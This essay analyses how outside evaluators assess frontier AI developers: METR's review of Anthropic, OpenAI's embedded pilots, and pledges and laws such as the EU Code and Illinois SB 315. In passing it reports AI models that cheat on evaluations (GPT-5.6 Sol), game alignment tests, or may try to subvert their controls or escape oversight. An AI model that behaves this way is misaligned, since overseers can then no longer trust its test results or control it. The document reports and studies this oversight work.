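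The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and AI use. Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced the new access. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) pointed out that METR did not have unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models.

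METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had been gaining on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

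METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it was trying to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

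The redactions matter because the public evidence doesn't settle how large the speed-up is. A speed-up of 1.1 would be barely noticeable, while 2.9 would mean almost three years of progress in one year, and which figure a reader gets depends on the method of analysis. METR saw more of the evidence, but found that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations. Outside scientists can't see that evidence, so they can't check whether METR chose the right interpretation.

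### The early-warning threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, compared Anthropic's public safety report from August with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, a finding that no test of a finished model could have produced.

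In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times.

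Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it was not false, but readers would have overestimated the company's certainty on a question that counted as a warning sign under its own policy. METR found this because it could read both versions, and it then published a judgment that Anthropic had reason to dislike. This is the best evidence so far that embedding evaluators in a company can hold it to account.

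A slightly earlier review suggests that formal rights only partly determine what evaluators can publish. On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the larger assessment under newer redaction terms. This is probably because the October review was lightweight and relied on a single document, while the November assessment used data that competitors would want. If evaluators see more of what a company considers valuable, they may be able to publish a smaller share of it.

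### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI set out its principles for outside assessors in a document on 22 September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence held up and whether staff had followed the conditions they set themselves. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

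On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of models).

The longest commitment described is Apollo Research's. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, whether training encourages this, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

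METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI said METR would set its own priorities within the run and could sample its checkpoints. This access goes well beyond testing a finished model, but it covers only one run.

Transluce published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff would have six weeks from early December to assess how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. They would get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning text and selected tests and records. They could ask for more, but OpenAI would decide whether to grant it, and Transluce would report what it requested and what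 OpenAI refused. Transluce could not publish results about internal-only models, although Apollo's argument for embedding was mostly about those models. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve training, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

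Safety researchers said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say so if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

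OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, argued that assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most important to the safety claims under review.

The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a narrow pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them. He thought they might satisfy the White House Accord but concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce's description of its own access supports that conclusion.

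### The arrangements against the Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum letter listed five minimum conditions for credible embedded evaluation. The table applies those conditions to the two companies' arrangements as the parties and journalists have described them.

| Condition | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control | Mostly met: METR took no payment and Anthropic has no veto, but it can redact | Mixed: Transluce takes no payment and controls its text, but OpenAI approves its staff; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
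| Several organisations with different expertise take part | Partly met: Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture | Met: four organisations have different tasks |
| Evaluators can publish their evidence, with narrow and temporary redactions, and speak freely to the board | Not met in November: Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the key evidence | Partly met: a board committee gets Transluce's full findings, but the public gets no results on internal-only models |
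| Evaluators are safe from retaliation, including loss of funding | Unclear: METR doesn't rely on Anthropic's money but does rely on its permission | Unclear: Transluce can take disputes to the board committee, but OpenAI controls access |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Largely met on paper since October | Not met |

Anthropic comes closer to meeting the condition on access, and OpenAI has brought in more organisations to do embedded work. Neither arrangement meets the condition on publishing evidence, the one that matters most to people outside the companies.

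### Money, goodwill and retaliation

According to its website, METR does not charge the companies it assesses, though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and free use of their models. Getting permission is therefore a bigger problem for METR than money, because donors cannot give it access to the inside of a company such as Anthropic.

Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff and was too close to the people it would assess. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges wrote that an accountant with comparable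 ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

The November publications answer part of this. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have written that the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, or stated so prominently how much Anthropic had redacted. But personal ties could still affect smaller judgments that no outsider would see, such as which redactions to contest. The objection about authority also stands, because METR can publish a warning but can't make Anthropic act on it.

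Employees who talk to evaluators may face a more direct risk. If a company dismissed someone for sharing confidential information with an evaluator, colleagues would probably be more careful about what they said. The Evaluator Forum's condition on retaliation protects evaluators from the company, but it does not mention the employees who speak to them.

### Access is not evidence

Good access does little for the public if the evaluator can report only a verdict. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about safety are mostly too vague for anyone to verify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to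 escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may show only that the model has learned to do well on such tests.

Cotra therefore wanted outside investigators to spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, and to publish as much of that evidence as possible. Scientists elsewhere could then draw their own conclusions, and other companies could copy whatever worked. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which they can't do if the evaluator only states that risk is low. Cotra cited METR's report on the Hugging Face incident as an example. It included an appendix on methods, though not the prompts or code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the people who wrote the report.

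Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes a different approach, proposing that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows that design. The two approaches are compatible when a claim is precise enough to be disproved. For example, a single clear case would disprove "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use", one of the claims Apollo will assess. Finding no such case would be weaker evidence, since it would depend on which records Apollo could search and how well. Apollo warned that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

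METR's November assessment of Anthropic fell short of Cotra's standard, mostly because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic's reason for them deserves some weight, because evidence of how AI speeds up AI research could help competitors speed up theirs, and a faster race would increase the danger. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead could give the same reason, and the public can't tell the two motives apart. METR's description of the missing evidence gives readers a sense of how much they haven't seen, but doesn't let them judge it.

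## What pledges and laws require

Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators into their offices voluntarily. Since 2024, governments and companies have also produced pledges, agreements and laws on outside testing, which create different duties. A company may have to say whether and how it uses outside evaluators. It may have to give evaluators access to its models. It may have to undergo a compliance audit, which checks whether it did what its own policy or the law requires. Or it may have to hold back a model until the model passes an outside test. Only this last duty would make a model's release depend on an evaluator's findings.

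### Describing the use of outside evaluators

On 21 May 2024, three days before Stein-Perlman's post, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised to explain "how, if at all," they involved outsiders in assessing their models and in checking that they followed their frameworks. The words "if at all" meant a company could keep this promise by stating that it involved no outsiders.

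The Seoul commitments carry no penalty, so when 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in 2025 of breaking them over Gemini 2.5 Pro, an open letter was about the strongest response available.

American states have since put a similar duty into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must report how far such evaluators were involved. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, developers must publish a framework that addresses "third-party evaluations", among other subjects, and update it every year. The law covers "large frontier developers", which MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) describes as companies with over $500 million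 in revenue.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that California, New York and Illinois enforce these laws through nearly identical mechanisms. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer violates the duty to describe its use of outside evaluators by giving a false account or none, but not by working without them.

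### Giving evaluators access

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after their public release. British ministers had claimed to have such an arrangement since 2023, but no published text supported the claim. Later in 2024, Britain and the US jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The August announcement did not specify how long the US institute would have with a model, and it gave the institute no power to delay a release.

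The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and that September both companies described their continuing work with it. The government's informal influence may now go further than the 2024 agreements did. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed law requiring approval before a model's release would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration already does.

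The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is much vaguer. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither Google nor Meta signed.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the most detailed access requirements. Its safety chapter is for providers of models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A signatory must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test such a model, in addition to its own staff, and must give them enough access, information and time to test it properly. Depending on the test, that can include access to a version with minimal safeguards,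 the model's reasoning text and its internal activations. The Code's indicative period for most tests is at least 20 business days, which Charnock and colleagues adopted for their Access Levels. Most of the testing periods that companies have disclosed were shorter.

There are two exceptions. A signatory can skip outside tests for a particular risk if it shows that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while there are few evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help the field grow.

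The Code is voluntary and helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to show its compliance with the Act another way. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

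### Undergoing a compliance audit

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect a year earlier, but it also delays some other duties until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It sets rules on what auditors can see, how long companies keep the results and what they publish. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) accurately describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor verifies the company's conduct, but does not have to measure what the model can do.

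The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also relies mainly on audits. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

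- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to a year-end deadline. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying they would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by then. That wording sounds broader than checking internal controls, and could include testing the model. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore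 comply by signing a contract on 31 December, before the auditor has examined anything.

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements, and the task force in charge of it has no statutory authority. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the Accord leaves the companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. Similarly, the White House commitments of 2023 did not specify who would audit the technology, O'Brien and Miller reported at the time.

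### Holding back a model

None of these instruments makes a release depend on passing an outside test. At Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether the risks are below them. Under the EU Code, a signatory may likewise proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, though the Commission can step in if it disagrees.

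Three bills before the US Congress, none of them passed, would change this. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent verification organisations to do the assessments. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately.

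| Instrument | Describe outside evaluation | Give evaluators access | Undergo a compliance audit | Wait for a pass in an outside test | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes | "As appropriate" | No | No | No penalty |
| US institute agreements, August 2024 | No | Yes, to the government | No | No | No announced penalty |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Yes, to the regulator | Yes, with two exceptions | No general audit | No | Fines and orders under the AI Act |
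| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Yes | Only to the auditor | Yes, from 2028 | No | Civil penalties |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Left to the company | Yes, of internal controls | No | No penalty |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | "Where appropriate" | No | No | No penalty |

### A company that keeps its own rules

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue publishes a safety framework under which its own staff test every new model for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. The company states in the framework that it does not use outside evaluators. Staff run each test on schedule, record the results honestly, and release a model only if it scores below the company's limits.

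This company probably meets its duty in Illinois to describe outside evaluation, provided the state accepts "we use none" as an answer. From 2028 an auditor would compare its records with its framework and find that it had kept every promise, so it could get a clean audit in a year when no outsider had tried to make its model help with a biological weapon. It would also have kept the Seoul commitment to explain its use of outsiders. If it signed the White House Accord, it could hire the same auditor to check its internal controls, and if it signed the Paris Call, it could argue that outside testing was not appropriate.

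A company that released a model without using independent evaluators would break only the EU Code, and only if it had signed the Code, sold the model in Europe and qualified for none of the exceptions. No pledge or law requires a company to wait for an outside evaluator to approve a model before releasing it.

Suppose a competitor gives METR and UK AISI a month to test a version of its model without safeguards and lets them publish everything they find, but skips one of the internal tests its framework requires. The competitor would fail the Illinois audit, even though the public would know far more about its model.

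### Whether only regulation could bind companies

Stein-Perlman predicted in 2024 that only regulation would bind companies to meaningful external evaluations, and so far he has mostly been right. The EU Code is the only one of the six instruments that combines outside tests of models with a real threat of penalties, which comes from the law behind the Code. Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes deeper than anything the Code describes, but Anthropic can end it.

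The prediction was about what would bind companies, though, and they have done a good deal without being required to. For example, OpenAI turned off its safeguards for UK AISI's cyber tests even though no law made it do so. Regulation also doesn't guarantee a meaningful evaluation. Illinois has the strictest audit rule of any American state but doesn't require outside testing of models.

He cautioned that no existing evaluation was good enough to impose on companies. This caution still applies. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for METR to measure it reliably, and legislators could not base a pass mark on results like that. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US group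 that works on civil rights in technology, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

But the caveat is mainly a reason not to make release depend on passing a test. A law can require a company to let qualified outsiders test a model without fixing a score in advance, as the EU Code does. It can also let a regulator delay a model's release if a test reveals a dangerous ability, even though failing to find one would prove little.

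### The case for mandatory assessment, and the risks

AVERI's *Frontier AI Auditing*, a framework from January 2026, makes the broadest case for auditing every leading developer. It argues that outsiders cannot verify safety claims from public information, so auditors need deep and secure access to what companies keep private. They would assess a company's practices and models against both outside standards and the company's own claims. The framework defines four AI Assurance Levels, from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends the first level as a baseline for the industry and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It considers the upper levels unachievable without further research.

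Readers could use the levels to judge how much confidence an audit deserves, which they can't do from the word "audited" alone. AVERI exists to promote auditing, so its enthusiasm is to be expected, but its admission about the upper levels makes the proposal more credible.

The Center for Democracy and Technology accepts that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest. But in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), it warns that badly designed schemes could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that mandated audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

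In AI safety, too, a company could point to its clean audit after an accident as evidence that it had been careful, even if the audit never covered the danger involved. Auditing a company against its own framework also encourages vague promises, because the easiest way to pass is to commit to less. Illinois limits this by listing subjects that every framework must address, but a company still decides much of what it promises on each.

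A professional auditor argued in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that the White House Accord needs rules for auditors, so that those who do the work properly don't lose business to those who don't. He would benefit from such rules, but the problem is real when each company picks its own auditor and there is no standard for an adequate audit.

These warnings are a better reason to specify what evaluators must do than to leave their work voluntary. The EU Code already does some of this by setting standards for evaluators' skills, access and time. Illinois could add a requirement for outside tests of dangerous capabilities to its compliance audit. The developer in the example above would then have to change its framework to pass.
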